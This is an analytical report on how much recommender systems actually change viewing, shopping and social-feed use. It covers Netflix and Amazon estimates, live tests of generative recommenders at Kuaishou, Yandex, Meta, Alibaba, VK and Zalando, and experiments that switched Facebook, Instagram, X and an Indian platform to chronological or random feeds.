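Companies often describe a recommender's importance by the share of use that passes through it. In 2015, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that Netflix's recommender influenced the choice of about 80% of hours streamed, and that search accounted for the other 20%. Yet in the simulation, random recommendations lower the chance of playing something by only 16%. The two figures are compatible because people who found a good film on the home page would often have found it, or another one, without help.

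The invented two-title catalogue shows the same gap. When Netflix recommends the drama, the drama accounts for 88% of the member's plays. Without the recommendation, the member's chance of playing anything falls by only 37%, because they would often have chosen the drama or the comedy anyway.

The 80% measures hours and the 16% measures days with a play. A member who watches one episode in a day instead of three does not change the 16%, so the loss in hours could be larger. In 2015, Netflix also counted the algorithm behind "Continue Watching" as part of its recommender, while the simulation leaves that row unchanged. Random recommendations still show people titles, and an empty home page might do worse.

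Amazon shows a similar gap between the page views that come through recommendations and those that recommendations cause. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, analysed visits to the shop by 2.1 million people over nine months in 2013 and 2014. About 30% of product page views came from clicks on recommendations. But someone who clicks on a recommended hat while looking at winter gloves might well have searched for a hat anyway.

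To separate the two cases, Sharma and colleagues looked for products that suddenly got many more visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed level. Level direct visits suggest that interest in the recommended product had not risen on its own, so the recommendation caused any additional clicks. Dividing those clicks by the additional visitors gives the share of visitors who see a page only because it was recommended. Across more than 4,000 such products, they concluded that at least 75% of the visits made by clicking recommendations would probably have happened anyway.

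That estimate covers only the "Customers who bought this also bought" list, and only products with sudden bursts of traffic. It fits the result of a randomised experiment that the team cites. For a month in 2012, a Latin American shopping site showed recommendations to some of 600,000 users. The recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9%, far less than the share of traffic that typically passes through recommendations.

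### Sixty days of improvements in a live test

Netflix also tests its progress with holdbacks. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 8,559,252 subscribers got either a frozen recommender or one that Netflix kept improving for 60 days between February and April 2025.

The improvements were routine. Engineers changed the design and training of the ranking model, for example by having one model make several kinds of prediction. They adjusted how heavily training weighted plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings, added specialised ranking models for particular screens, and updated the training data. Both groups had personalised, learned recommendations throughout, so the test measures the value of refining a mature system.

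| Measure per member | Lift |
|---|---|
| Different titles played | 1.2% |
| Plays | 0.62% |
| Hours viewed | 0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | 0.21% |

The lifts in plays, hours and days held steady or grew from week to week, so they are unlikely to reflect only the novelty of a changed page. Netflix (2026) told shareholders in July that members had watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of the year, up 2% on a year earlier. A 0.37% lift on that total would be about 360 million hours.

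Members found more to watch, but the titles they played were no better suited to them on average. The number of titles they watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day of viewing rose 1.3%, and the number of positive ratings they gave rose 0.57%. Both measures fell slightly as a share of all titles started. Aridor and colleagues suggest that members were less sure about the additional titles they played, which lowers the average even if their other choices were as good as before.

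Viewing also moved from the most-played 5% of titles to the next 45%, while the remaining half's share barely changed. The concentration of recommendations, measured by HHI, fell by 5.7%, and the concentration of plays by 1.2%. The fall was probably smaller for plays because members can still search for a hit that has dropped off their home page. None of the changes aimed to promote less popular titles, so this was a side effect of better matching. The shift also agrees with the simulation, in which moderately popular titles gained most from targeting.

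Aridor and colleagues compare the 0.21% rise in days with a play to the 4% gain that the simulation attributes to progress since matrix factorisation. Two months of work produced about a twentieth of the simulated gain. At that pace, Netflix would have gained 4% in a little over three years and about 13% in ten.

The pace has therefore probably varied, or the gains do not add up over time. A frozen recommender may also get worse as the catalogue changes, in which case part of the 0.21% comes from avoiding that decline.

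The newest generation produced a lift of similar size in one step. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced Netflix's chain of separate models with a single transformer that generates the home page row by row. In a 14-day A/B test, the best of five versions raised the engagement measure Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24%, with a margin of error from 0.17% to 0.30%. Wang and colleagues call this one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. They do not name the measure, so the gain may not be comparable with the 0.21%.

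### How firm is the 4%?

Zielnicki and colleagues present the 4% as an answer to the researchers who found that many new recommenders do no better than older ones. The answer is incomplete because Zielnicki's team used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, and the critics' main complaint was that new models beat badly tuned old ones.

Netflix's experience suggests that tuning matters. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues report in *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021) that the company's first neural networks brought no significant improvement over well-tuned simpler methods. The networks outperformed the simpler methods once the team gave them more kinds of information. Giving one model the exact time of each past play, instead of sorting times into categories, improved its offline ranking score by more than 30 percentage points. Some large offline gains disappeared in live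 tests, and the team had to find offline measures that followed live results more closely.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in offline tests of the latest model. Making it 7.5 times larger reduced its prediction error by about 1.3%, while giving it richer information about the member reduced the error by about 6.9%. Part of the 4% therefore probably comes from data that matrix factorisation cannot easily use, and part from its lack of tuning. Running a tuned matrix factorisation, or the simple linear model EASE, through the same simulation would help separate the two effects.

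The recommender Netflix actually had in 2015 mixed personal predictions with popularity and short-term trends, and used separate algorithms for different rows. It was presumably better than plain matrix factorisation, which would make the real gain since then smaller than 4%. The holdback is stronger evidence that modern improvements raise engagement, because its comparison group used Netflix's real system, but it covers only two months.

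The estimates could also be too low, because the bonus in the model reflects how members respond to recommendations they have learned to trust. If Netflix filled the home page with random titles, people would probably stop paying attention to it, and some might cancel. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore consider their estimates likely lower bounds. But members would also have time to adapt, for example by searching more, as Alibaba's customers did when the shop stopped personalising its home page. The model includes plays that come from search, but does not account for members learning to search more often. The long-run loss could therefore be larger or smaller than the simulated one.

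Netflix employees wrote both studies, and the company owns the data, so outsiders cannot rerun the analyses. Most of the employees held a financial stake in Netflix when the first study appeared. They do disclose the details a critic most needs, the untuned baseline and the uniform bonus.

### The billion-dollar estimate

The best-known figure for the value of Netflix's recommender comes from Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who wrote in 2015, when Netflix had about 65 million members, that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year. They reasoned that members who quickly find something to watch are less likely to cancel, so they pay for longer and Netflix has to recruit fewer replacements. They reported that this work had, over the years, reduced the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points, to the low single digits.

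Cancellations matter so much because they determine how long members stay and how many the service must replace. In a hypothetical service with 65 million members, the average member stays 20 months if 5% cancel each month and 33 months if 3% cancel. At the lower rate, the service needs 1.3 million fewer new members each month to stay the same size.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt did not publish the calculation behind their $1 billion figure or say what they were comparing the recommender with. Zielnicki and colleagues read the figure as the cost of replacing matrix factorisation with a list of popular titles. They add that, by Netflix's internal estimates, going back from the current system to matrix factorisation would now cost a similar amount. A loss of $1 billion would be about 2% of the $51.0 to $51.4 billion in revenue that Netflix forecasts for 2026.

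Netflix also hasn't published that conversion from engagement to money, and the two do not rise and fall in proportion. It told shareholders in July 2026 that "not all hours are equal". It expects live programmes to make up about 1% of viewing hours in 2026, yet live events accounted for six of its ten biggest days for new sign-ups in the past five years.

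## What do the largest and generative models add in live tests?

In most live tests that companies have published since mid-2025, the newest recommenders increased time on a service by less than 1%, or sales by up to about 2%. Nearly all of these tests compare the new model with another personalised, learned system that engineers have refined for years, so they measure the gain from size and design rather than the gain over a simple rule. In the exception below, a shopping video feed had shown the newest videos first, and matching videos to each customer's taste raised the number of videos people watched at least halfway by about 50%.

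### Replacing the pipeline with one model

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with about 400 million daily users, introduced the generative recommender OneRec in 2025. Its old system had a separate model for each stage, and more than half of the resources used to serve recommendations went to communication and storage.

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test with 5% of traffic on Kuaishou's main app and its sister app, Kuaishou Lite. The generative model alone barely changed time in the app, which rose by 0.01% on the main app and 0.06% on Lite, and likes fell by 2.00% and 2.64%. A second version added a separate reward model, trained to predict users' responses, to choose among the generated videos. It raised time in the app by 0.54% and 1.24%.

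More than half of those gains came from fresher results. At busy times, Kuaishou had been saving computing by showing people recommendations left over from their earlier requests, and OneRec replaced these with new ones. The team therefore added a group in which the old pipeline always computed new recommendations. Against that group, OneRec's gain was 0.20% on the main app and 0.55% on Lite, where likes fell by 1.71%. These figures imply that always computing new recommendations improved the old pipeline's result on the main app by about 0.34%, so the generative model without the reward model would probably have done worse than that version of the pipeline. Doing so all the time would have been expensive, however, and the team puts OneRec's operating cost at 10.6% of the old pipeline's.

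OneRec did far better in Kuaishou's local-services section, where it raised gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold, by 21%. The old system there may have had more room for improvement than the one behind the main feeds.

Yandex's music service also simplified its pipeline, with no clear change in total listening time. In *Gryphon*, Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) replaced more than 15 sources of candidate tracks, and the model that narrowed down their 10,000 suggestions, with one generative model that supplies 1,000. The final ranking model stayed the same. In a seven-day test, total listening time rose by 0.25%, which was not statistically significant. The share of active users rose by 0.43% and the number of unfinished tracks fell by 1.3%, both statistically significant changes.

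Gryphon had looked much stronger offline, where it placed the track a person played next among its top 1,000 candidates 86% of the time, against 66% for a large transformer that Yandex already used. But in the live system that transformer was only one of many sources of candidates, and the others presumably supplied many of the tracks it missed.

X's January 2026 code release confirms that people at X still set the weights, discounts and filters around the transformer. It adds no evidence about engagement, because published code can't show whether people use the feed more.

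Generative systems also need choices of this kind, often in a different part of the system. Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals, and OneRec's engineers build them into the reward used to train the model. By changing that reward, they cut the exposure of viral videos by 9.59% without a noticeable change in time spent. They call their reward design "still very rudimentary".

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) brought back some separate parts, adding components for watch time, shares and new videos, each with a fixed quota of candidates. Over seven days on Kwai Brazil, an overseas version of the app, the model raised time per device by 0.37% compared with the earlier OneRec. The separate ranking stages that follow the model remained in place.

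### Longer histories

Larger models can use more of a person's viewing history. OneRec takes in the 20 most recent videos, 256 videos the person engaged with strongly, and a lifetime history of up to 100,000 videos. To reduce the computation needed for the lifetime history, it groups similar videos, represents each group by its most typical member, and compresses the result into 128 lists of numbers.

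Adding more customer history to a ranking model stops helping at some point. In *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization*, Dzhoha and Malykh (2026) extended the history used by the fashion retailer Zalando's ranking transformer from 60 days to 360. Offline accuracy stopped improving after about two months, or 100 actions, while training took at least five times as long. The transformer compares every action in a customer's history with the others, so doubling the history roughly quadruples that part of the work.

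A simple average of older behaviour worked better. Dzhoha and Malykh took the lists of numbers that describe the look and text of every item a customer had interacted with between 60 days and a year ago, averaged them, and gave the transformer the result as an extra input. Giving more weight to recent items made the average less useful, perhaps because the transformer already covers recent behaviour. In a live test across 25 markets, engagement (mostly additions to wish lists and baskets) rose by 0.61% and revenue by 0.42%. The gain came from customers browsing the shop, whose engagement rose by 1.16%. Engagement did not change measurably among customers who typed a search, who had already told the shop what they wanted.

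The longest test of this kind measured sales. *KuaFu* (2026) replaced customer profiles built from one year of behaviour and refreshed monthly with profiles built from two years and refreshed weekly, using the same amount of computing. After switching everyone else, the company kept 5% of visitors on the old profiles for ten more months. Gross merchandise value was 1.37% higher with the new profiles, with a margin of error from 0.71% to 2.03%. Both groups had the same ranking model, so the gain came from the new profiles, but the test can't show how much was due to the longer history and how much to the more frequent updates.

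### Shared descriptions of items

Generative recommenders usually identify items by Semantic IDs, codes that items can share, which let a model apply what it has learned to new items. OneRec derives each video's codes from its caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames, and training gives similar representations to videos that appeal to the same people.

The drawback is that several items can share the same codes, and the model then cannot tell them apart. In *Beyond Semantic IDs*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at Meta, where the task was to suggest creators a person does not yet follow. In one set-up, each combination of codes stood for 3.8 creators on average, and the system chose among them by popularity. When the model found the right codes, the right creator made the final top 15 only 47% of the time.

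The Meta team instead gave every popular creator a separate token in a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Offline, the share of cases with the right creator in the top 15 rose from 24% to 43%. The live test had two comparison groups, one with Meta's classic ranker and one with a ranker that also used shared codes. All four measures rose relative to both groups, but most gains were close to zero. Overall consumption rose by 0.01% to 0.11%. The largest gain, a 0.66% rise in engagement with the product compared with the classic ranker, was borderline statistically significant.

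Separate tokens also need many training examples per creator. Liu and colleagues at Meta repeated the comparison on public click data from Kuaishou, using the same top-15 measure. Popularity ranking scored 2.35%, above the model with shared codes (1.86%) but below the one with separate tokens (2.76%). That dataset had about 331 training examples per creator. On a smaller dataset with about five examples per creator, the best simple rule scored 1.76% and the separate-token model scored 0.75%. The team recommends separate tokens only for well-known creators and conventional methods for the rest.

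### Building the list as a whole

Many rankers score each item separately. A generative ranker chooses the first item, then rescores the others based on that choice. Suppose a shop scores two similar pairs of running shoes at 0.9 and 0.8 and some socks at 0.6. Separate scoring puts both pairs of shoes on top. If a generative ranker lowers the second pair's score to 0.4 after choosing the first, the socks move up to second place.

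Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, tested such a ranker on its home-page recommendations. The old system ranked ordinary products first, and a separate step then mixed in advertisements and items from other parts of the business. In *UGR*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced both steps with one model that builds the list from about 1,000 candidates of all kinds. The test ran for more than 14 days on at least 5% of the service's traffic. Gross merchandise value rose by 2.10% and transactions by 3.29%. If "transactions" means orders, the average order value fell by about 1%.

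A third group got the generative model for ordinary products only, with the old mixing step after it. Gross merchandise value rose by 1.38% there, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on the mixed list. In offline tests, the model ranked about as well with the 30 best ordinary products as with all 500. Some of the gain may have been taken from other parts of the app, if the figures count only purchases made through these recommendations. When Alibaba stopped personalising its home page in 2019, search recovered about half of the lost sales, so a better home page could also take sales from search.

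Kuaishou tried the same idea with a larger model. Its existing system used dozens of models to propose hundreds of lists and another to choose among them. In *GoalRank*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one large model to produce the list directly. On the company's own data, the model's six-video list included 69.9% of the videos a person went on to watch, against 55.8% for the best alternative, a 25% improvement. In a live test of at least two weeks, the model raised time in the app by 0.149%. Kuaishou deployed a mixture of the new and old systems, although the mixture had raised it by only 0.092%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single model adapts less easily when business goals change.

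### Changing what people watch without adding time

A much smaller model changed viewing habits more than any of these. VK, a Russian social network, replaced only the part of its short-video ranker that predicts watch time. The new model has 1.5 million parameters, up from 1.3 million.

The main change is that the model predicts the distribution of watch times. Suppose half the viewers of one video skip it at once and half watch for 60 seconds, while everyone watches another video for 30 seconds. A model that predicts only the average gives both videos 30 seconds. In *Hierarchical Exponential–Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a quick skip separately and use three bell curves to describe the watch times of people who stay, so the ranker can treat the two videos differently.

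In the live test, the number of videos per session rose by 9.26%, from 28.5 to 31.2. Views shorter than three seconds fell by 6.23%, dislikes fell by 8.34% and shares rose by 14.59%. Total viewing time was almost unchanged (−0.03%), so people must have watched each video for less time on average, had fewer sessions, or both. The number of sessions multiplied by the average time per video fell by about 8.5%.

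Gulevskaia and colleagues interpret the result as fewer unwanted videos rather than more consumption, and the drop in dislikes supports this interpretation. A service's judgment of the model would depend on the metric it used, because time spent showed no gain while session depth showed one of the largest gains in recent publications.

### A shopping feed that had shown the newest videos first

Zalando also runs a feed of short videos by creators. New videos arrive constantly and have no viewing history, which is a severe case of cold start. The baseline was a simple rule that put the newest videos first.

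The company first tried to beat that rule with a learned model, which brought no measurable gain in live tests. Mirylenka, Malykh and colleagues (2026), in *VCG*, give three reasons. The model represented each customer by their shopping behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people watch for inspiration. It relied on creators' tags, which were often missing, and it had no information about what the videos looked like.

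The second method compares images:

1. A pretrained image model, which Zalando adapted with about 200 million pairs of fashion images and texts, turns ten frames of each video into lists of numbers. Their average describes the video.
2. The same model does this for the products a customer has interacted with. Their average, with recent products weighing more, describes the customer.
3. The score is the product of the two lists, as in matrix factorisation, and the highest-scoring videos come first.

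In a four-week test, the number of videos that people watched at least halfway rose by 50% (margin of error 22% to 78%). People started about 8% more videos, which could be chance, and were 39% more likely to reach the halfway point of those they started. The gain lasted all four weeks. Ordinary offline scores had shown no significant improvement, which the team attributes to exposure bias. Revenue and customer retention did not measurably change during the test.

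The 50% figure doesn't measure the gain from replacing a small recommender with a large one, because the new method added personalisation and a powerful image model at once. But its ranking step is only two averages and a multiplication, with nothing fitted to behaviour in the video feed. Ranking by popularity, or showing the newest videos in a customer's favourite category, might have closed part of the gap. The figure also covers a single feature with a weak starting point, whereas Kuaishou's percentages refer to total time spent in the app.

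### Why published lifts are probably too high

Companies publish only some of their tests, so outsiders cannot count the unpublished failures. *ConAlign* (2026), which describes another Kuaishou system, states that most algorithm changes in mature recommenders have negligible or even negative effects on long-term engagement. Yet most papers about new models report gains. Gryphon's flat listening time and Zalando's failed first model are exceptions, but both appear in papers that also report a success.

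Publishing only the successful tests also exaggerates the gains. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that each truly raise time spent by 0.05%, that the measured results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and that the company publishes only results of 0.1% or more. It would publish about 16 changes, with an average measured lift of 0.126%, two and a half times the true effect. The threshold and standard deviation in this example are close to real ones. Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% in time spent as significant, and one of its tests, in *PROMISE* (2026), had a margin of error of about ±0.08 points, or a standard deviation of about 0.04.

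Many of the tests are also too short for the novelty of a change to wear off. Tests of OneRec, Gryphon and several of the Kuaishou models below lasted about a week. VK guarded against this by running its test for a month, then swapping the two groups for two weeks. The effects kept their direction and size. Together with the ten-month sales test, this suggests that some gains last, but both tests improved the information or predictions in an existing system rather than introducing a new generative one.

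Adding up separate lifts can exaggerate progress further. Besides OneRec and GoalRank, Kuaishou's engineers have published at least five gains on the main app. PROMISE improves how a generative model searches for candidates, *UniFormer* (2026) enlarges the ranking model, and *HGenPush* (2026) chooses which videos to send as notifications. The other two work on the final list. *PSG* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds it two videos at a time, and *SWIM* (2026) improves the model that picks the best of about 70 candidate lists.

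| Change | What it replaced | Lift in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| GoalRank | Dozens of models proposing lists | 0.149% |
| OneRec | Old pipeline, partly with leftover results | 0.54% |
| PROMISE | A generative model with a standard search | 0.121% |
| UniFormer | The existing ranking model | 0.102% |
| HGenPush | A multi-stage notification system | 0.148% |
| PSG | A generator that adds one video at a time | 0.178% |
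| SWIM | An earlier model for picking lists | 0.351% |

These lifts add up to about 1.6%, but the true combined effect could be well below that. Three of the seven changes affect the same final stage, so they may fix some of the same problems. OneRec's figure also includes the benefit of fresher results. Only a holdback like Netflix's could measure the total.

### What a small percentage is worth

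Engineers at large companies usually reply that a gain of a fraction of a percent is large at their scale. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who spend over two hours a day in the app. SWIM's 0.351% gain comes to about 25 seconds a day per person, or 2.8 million hours a day in total.

In the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), Kuaishou engineers describe a ten-day test, in part of the local-services section, of a model that reasons about users before it recommends. They estimate additional revenue of hundreds of millions of yuan a year, more than five times the cost of the computing. This comparison uses revenue rather than profit and leaves out the cost of the engineers who built the system. Even so, the financial case for the model is sound for a company of this size, as long as the measured lift is real and lasts.

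The argument is much weaker for small services, which would earn far less from the same percentage lift and could not detect it. The PROMISE test needed about 20 million users per group to reach a margin of error of 0.08 points. With 20,000 users per group and similar behaviour, the margin would be about 2.5 points, several times larger than any lift in the table.

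## What happens when a ranked social feed is put in time order?

People use a social network less when it replaces their ranked feed with a simpler one. In the largest published experiment, on a TikTok-like Indian platform in 2023, users spent 35% less time in the app once it stopped personalizing their feed. Most of the new models in the previous section raised use by less than 1% over older machine-learning models, so a social network seems to gain far more from using machine learning to rank posts than from upgrading to the latest model.

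Political attitudes change much less. Three months of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 had no significant effect on the attitudes researchers measured. On X in 2023, opinions shifted among people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, but not among people who switched the other way.

### Order and pool

Switching to a chronological feed usually changes which posts can appear as well as their order, because the ranked feeds on X and Instagram also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Experiments that make this switch therefore measure the combined effect of both changes.

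Invented figures show why the mixture is hard to take apart. Suppose a service tried all four combinations and measured the minutes people spent there each day:

| | All accounts | Followed accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by prediction | 30 | 24 |
| Newest first | 6 | 20 |

The usual switch, which both removes strangers' posts and changes the order, lowers the time from 30 minutes to 20. If the service removed strangers' posts first, changing the order would then lower the time by 4 minutes. If it changed the order first, the time would fall by 24 minutes, and removing strangers' posts would then raise it by 14. Order matters much more in a pool of millions of posts, where a person sees only a tiny fraction, than in a pool of 50 that they could read in one sitting.

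*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) simulates the large pool with artificial users who like and reshare posts on a network built like TikTok, where any post can reach anyone. Under newest-first order, a post that got any response typically reached about 10 users. Under popularity ranking it reached about 4,560, but the share of posts that anyone liked fell from 8.1% to 0.1%. Luck largely decided which posts became popular, as it does on Hacker News. Across ten runs with identical settings, the average quality of what users saw varied over a range of 0.68 under popularity ranking, compared with 0.08 under newest first. Average quality was also lower under popularity ranking, at 0.03 compared with 0.38. TikTok's real ranking is learned and personalized, so the simulation is better evidence about popularity ranking than about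 the feeds people actually use.

A few live tests came closer to changing only the pool of posts. For several months, Facebook split its feed in two, with family and friends in one and companies, celebrities and media in the other. It dropped the idea in March 2018 (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*). During the 2020 US election, researchers removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Those users saw less political news and significantly less news from untrustworthy sources, according to Fortune (2023).

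Another experiment changed only what the ranking favoured. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the ranked X feeds of 1,256 American users during the 2024 election summer, without the company's help. Moving these posts down eased participants' negative feelings towards the other party, The Decoder reported. No participant got a chronological feed.

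The four experiments that replaced a ranked feed altogether differ in what they put in its place:

| Experiment | New order | New pool | Still personal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Newest first | Friends and followed accounts | Yes, through the user's connections |
| X, 2023 | Newest first | Followed accounts, without strangers | Yes, through the accounts followed |
| Indian platform, 2023 | Close to random | Unchanged, all posts in the user's language | No |
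| Facebook, 2018 | Almost unranked | Probably unchanged | Yes, through friends and groups |

All four experiments removed most or all of the machine learning. Only the Indian experiment also removed personalisation, which probably helps explain why its effect on use was so large.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The best-known experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to either a newest-first feed or the default ranking for three months. The academics worked with Meta, which owns both services, and said the company had no control over their findings.

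People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both services and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both services. But on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

None of this significantly changed how polarised people were, on issues or in their feelings about the other party, or how much they knew about politics. Meta publicly claimed more from the findings than the researchers did. Talia Stroud, one of the academics, told a reporter that "the conclusions of these papers don't support all of those statements", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. *Science*, which published the work, had written to Meta that the findings did not exonerate it.

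The disagreement is partly about what a null result can show. The experiment tested whether removing the ranking for three months changed the views of people who had used the ranked feed for years. If the ranking had already shaped their opinions, three months without it might not undo that.

### X, switched on and switched off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching users from a ranked feed to a chronological one and the reverse. In summer 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For you" feed and "Following", which shows followed accounts in time order. Of the American users who joined the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The team randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study, and 4,965 people finished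 it.

| | Moved from chronological to ranked | Moved from ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points (82.1% against 76.8%) | −1.6 points (78.9% against 80.5%), could be chance |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans care about | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | No clear change |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | No clear change |

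Each figure compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Moving to the ranked feed shifted people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party loyalty, hostility to the other party and wellbeing did not change in either direction.

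The right-hand column covers 3,759 people, three times as many as the left-hand one, so its missing effect is not due to a small sample.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while they had the ranked feed. That feed showed them more posts from political activists (27.3% of posts, against 21.5% in the chronological feed) and fewer from news outlets (11.3% against 26.7%), and some people began to follow accounts they saw there. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. If the movers' feeds were now put in time order, the share of conservative accounts in them would be 9 points higher than for people who had never moved.

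A user who switches to a chronological feed after years of ranking sees posts in a different order, but still from a pool of accounts that the ranking helped to build. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers only switched the ranking off. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the study. Those on the chronological feed were older, more often university-educated and more frequent users. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such traits and still found the asymmetry, but they cannot rule out differences in personality, such as a wish for control.

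The effect on use looks small compared with the 2020 result. Participants in the X experiment reported roughly how often they used the site, so the measure would not pick up someone who still opens it daily but leaves after five minutes. The results also come from one platform in one year. X has since rebuilt its ranking around a transformer, and nobody has published a repeat of the experiment on the new system.

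### An Indian platform without personalisation

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform of about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. It opens to a feed of trending text, images and videos. Few users follow anyone, so a feed of posts from followed accounts would have been almost empty. From February to December 2023, TipTop replaced the personal ranking for 2 million randomly chosen users and kept it for 6 million others. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

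TipTop's normal system works much like matrix factorisation. For the 2 million users, the engineers replaced the numbers that describe each user with random ones drawn from around the average user's. Kalra describes the result as random selection, but this feed probably still favoured posts with broad appeal. Posts picked with equal probability from the 2 million posts that Hindi speakers publish each day might have done worse.

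The analysis covers 231,814 active Hindi-language users. In the first month:

| | Normal ranking | Change with random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | Almost 7 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 19 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | | −20% |

Time spent fell much more than the number of posts viewed, which implies that people spent about a quarter less time on each post. They seem to have scrolled quickly past posts that did not interest them.

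The drop in time is about twice the 16% loss in Netflix's simulation of random titles, though Netflix's figure counts days with a play, not time. TipTop's users also had almost no other way to find what they liked, whereas Alibaba's customers could use the search bar. TipTop's users searched more when the feed got worse, but searches accounted for only 0.01% of the posts they viewed.

Kalra focused on toxic posts because of concern about online hatred of India's Muslim minority. Users who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment saw 49% fewer of them and viewed 23% fewer posts overall. Users who had seen the fewest saw slightly more and did not use the app less. People who still came across a toxic post were 18% more likely to share it, so sharing fell by less than viewing. A survey of over 8,000 users after the experiment, large enough to detect a gap of 5 points, found no difference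 in political attitudes. In a more recent summary in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributes the fall in exposure mainly to the keenest viewers of toxic posts spending less time on the platform.

The users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment reported spending more time on other platforms, so the 35% drop in time on one app overstates the drop in total time on social media.

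### Facebook's internal tests

A 2014 internal Facebook report, "Feed ranking is good", found that people who could turn the ranking off spent less time in their feeds, posted and interacted less, and logged in less often. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* describes the report, summarising coverage in the *Washington Post*.

The more detailed test dates from February 2018, when a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off the ranking for 0.05% of users, roughly a million people at Facebook's size. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) first reported the test from leaked documents, which Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) summarises. Engagement dropped significantly, people hid 50% more posts, and posts from Facebook groups rose to the top. Group posts were presumably in the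 pool already, and a busy group produces many more posts than a friend does, so time order would push group posts up.

Facebook also earned more money from these users, because they scrolled further and presumably passed more advertisements. TipTop's users viewed fewer posts. Kalra estimates that random selection for everyone would have cost TipTop about 4 million rupees in advertising revenue in a month, or roughly $48,000. A company's short-run income from a worse feed therefore depends on whether people scroll further or leave. Facebook's extra income would not have lasted if its users had later visited less.

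These are leaked reports of a company's own work, and the numbers behind "significantly" are not public, but the results point in the same direction as those of the academic experiments. In an undated note quoted by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and wrote that use drops immediately wherever Facebook disables ranking.

### Instagram's claim of a 50% fall

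In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing that when users switch off its recommendations, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction scores drop sharply. The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* reports his explanation that a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

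Instagram published no data with the claim. Mosseri did not say which measure of engagement he meant, over what period, or whether users had chosen the chronological feed or Instagram had assigned them to it. "As much as" also means 50% is the upper limit. A fall of that size is possible, given the 35% fall at TipTop, but the published experiments do not establish it for Instagram. The 2020 study included Instagram and found a substantial fall in time spent, so the direction of his claim is well supported.

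The explanation about brands and publishers has some support too. On X in 2023, news outlets' share of the chronological feed was more than twice their share of the ranked one. This is almost unavoidable, because accounts that post more take up more of a chronological feed. If a user follows 99 friends who each post once a week and one publisher that posts 30 times a day, the friends produce about 14 posts a day between them and the publisher fills 68% of the feed. The Next Web argues that Instagram helped cause the problem because its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting so much.

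A chronological feed can also limit how many posts it shows from each account. If the feed in this example showed at most two posts a day from any account, the publisher's share would fall to about 12%. This simple rule uses no personal data, and X already applies a softer version when it discounts an author's second and third posts. Mosseri's strong objection to a purely chronological feed is much weaker when the feed has a limit per account.

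Critics also dispute that a fall in engagement is a harm. The Next Web points out that the Australian bill exists because legislators regard time on the platform as the problem, so they want the result Mosseri warns about. Hutchinson (2026) similarly argues in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that less scrolling is bad for companies that depend on engagement but may be good for society. Meta itself has presented increased time on Instagram as a success of its AI.

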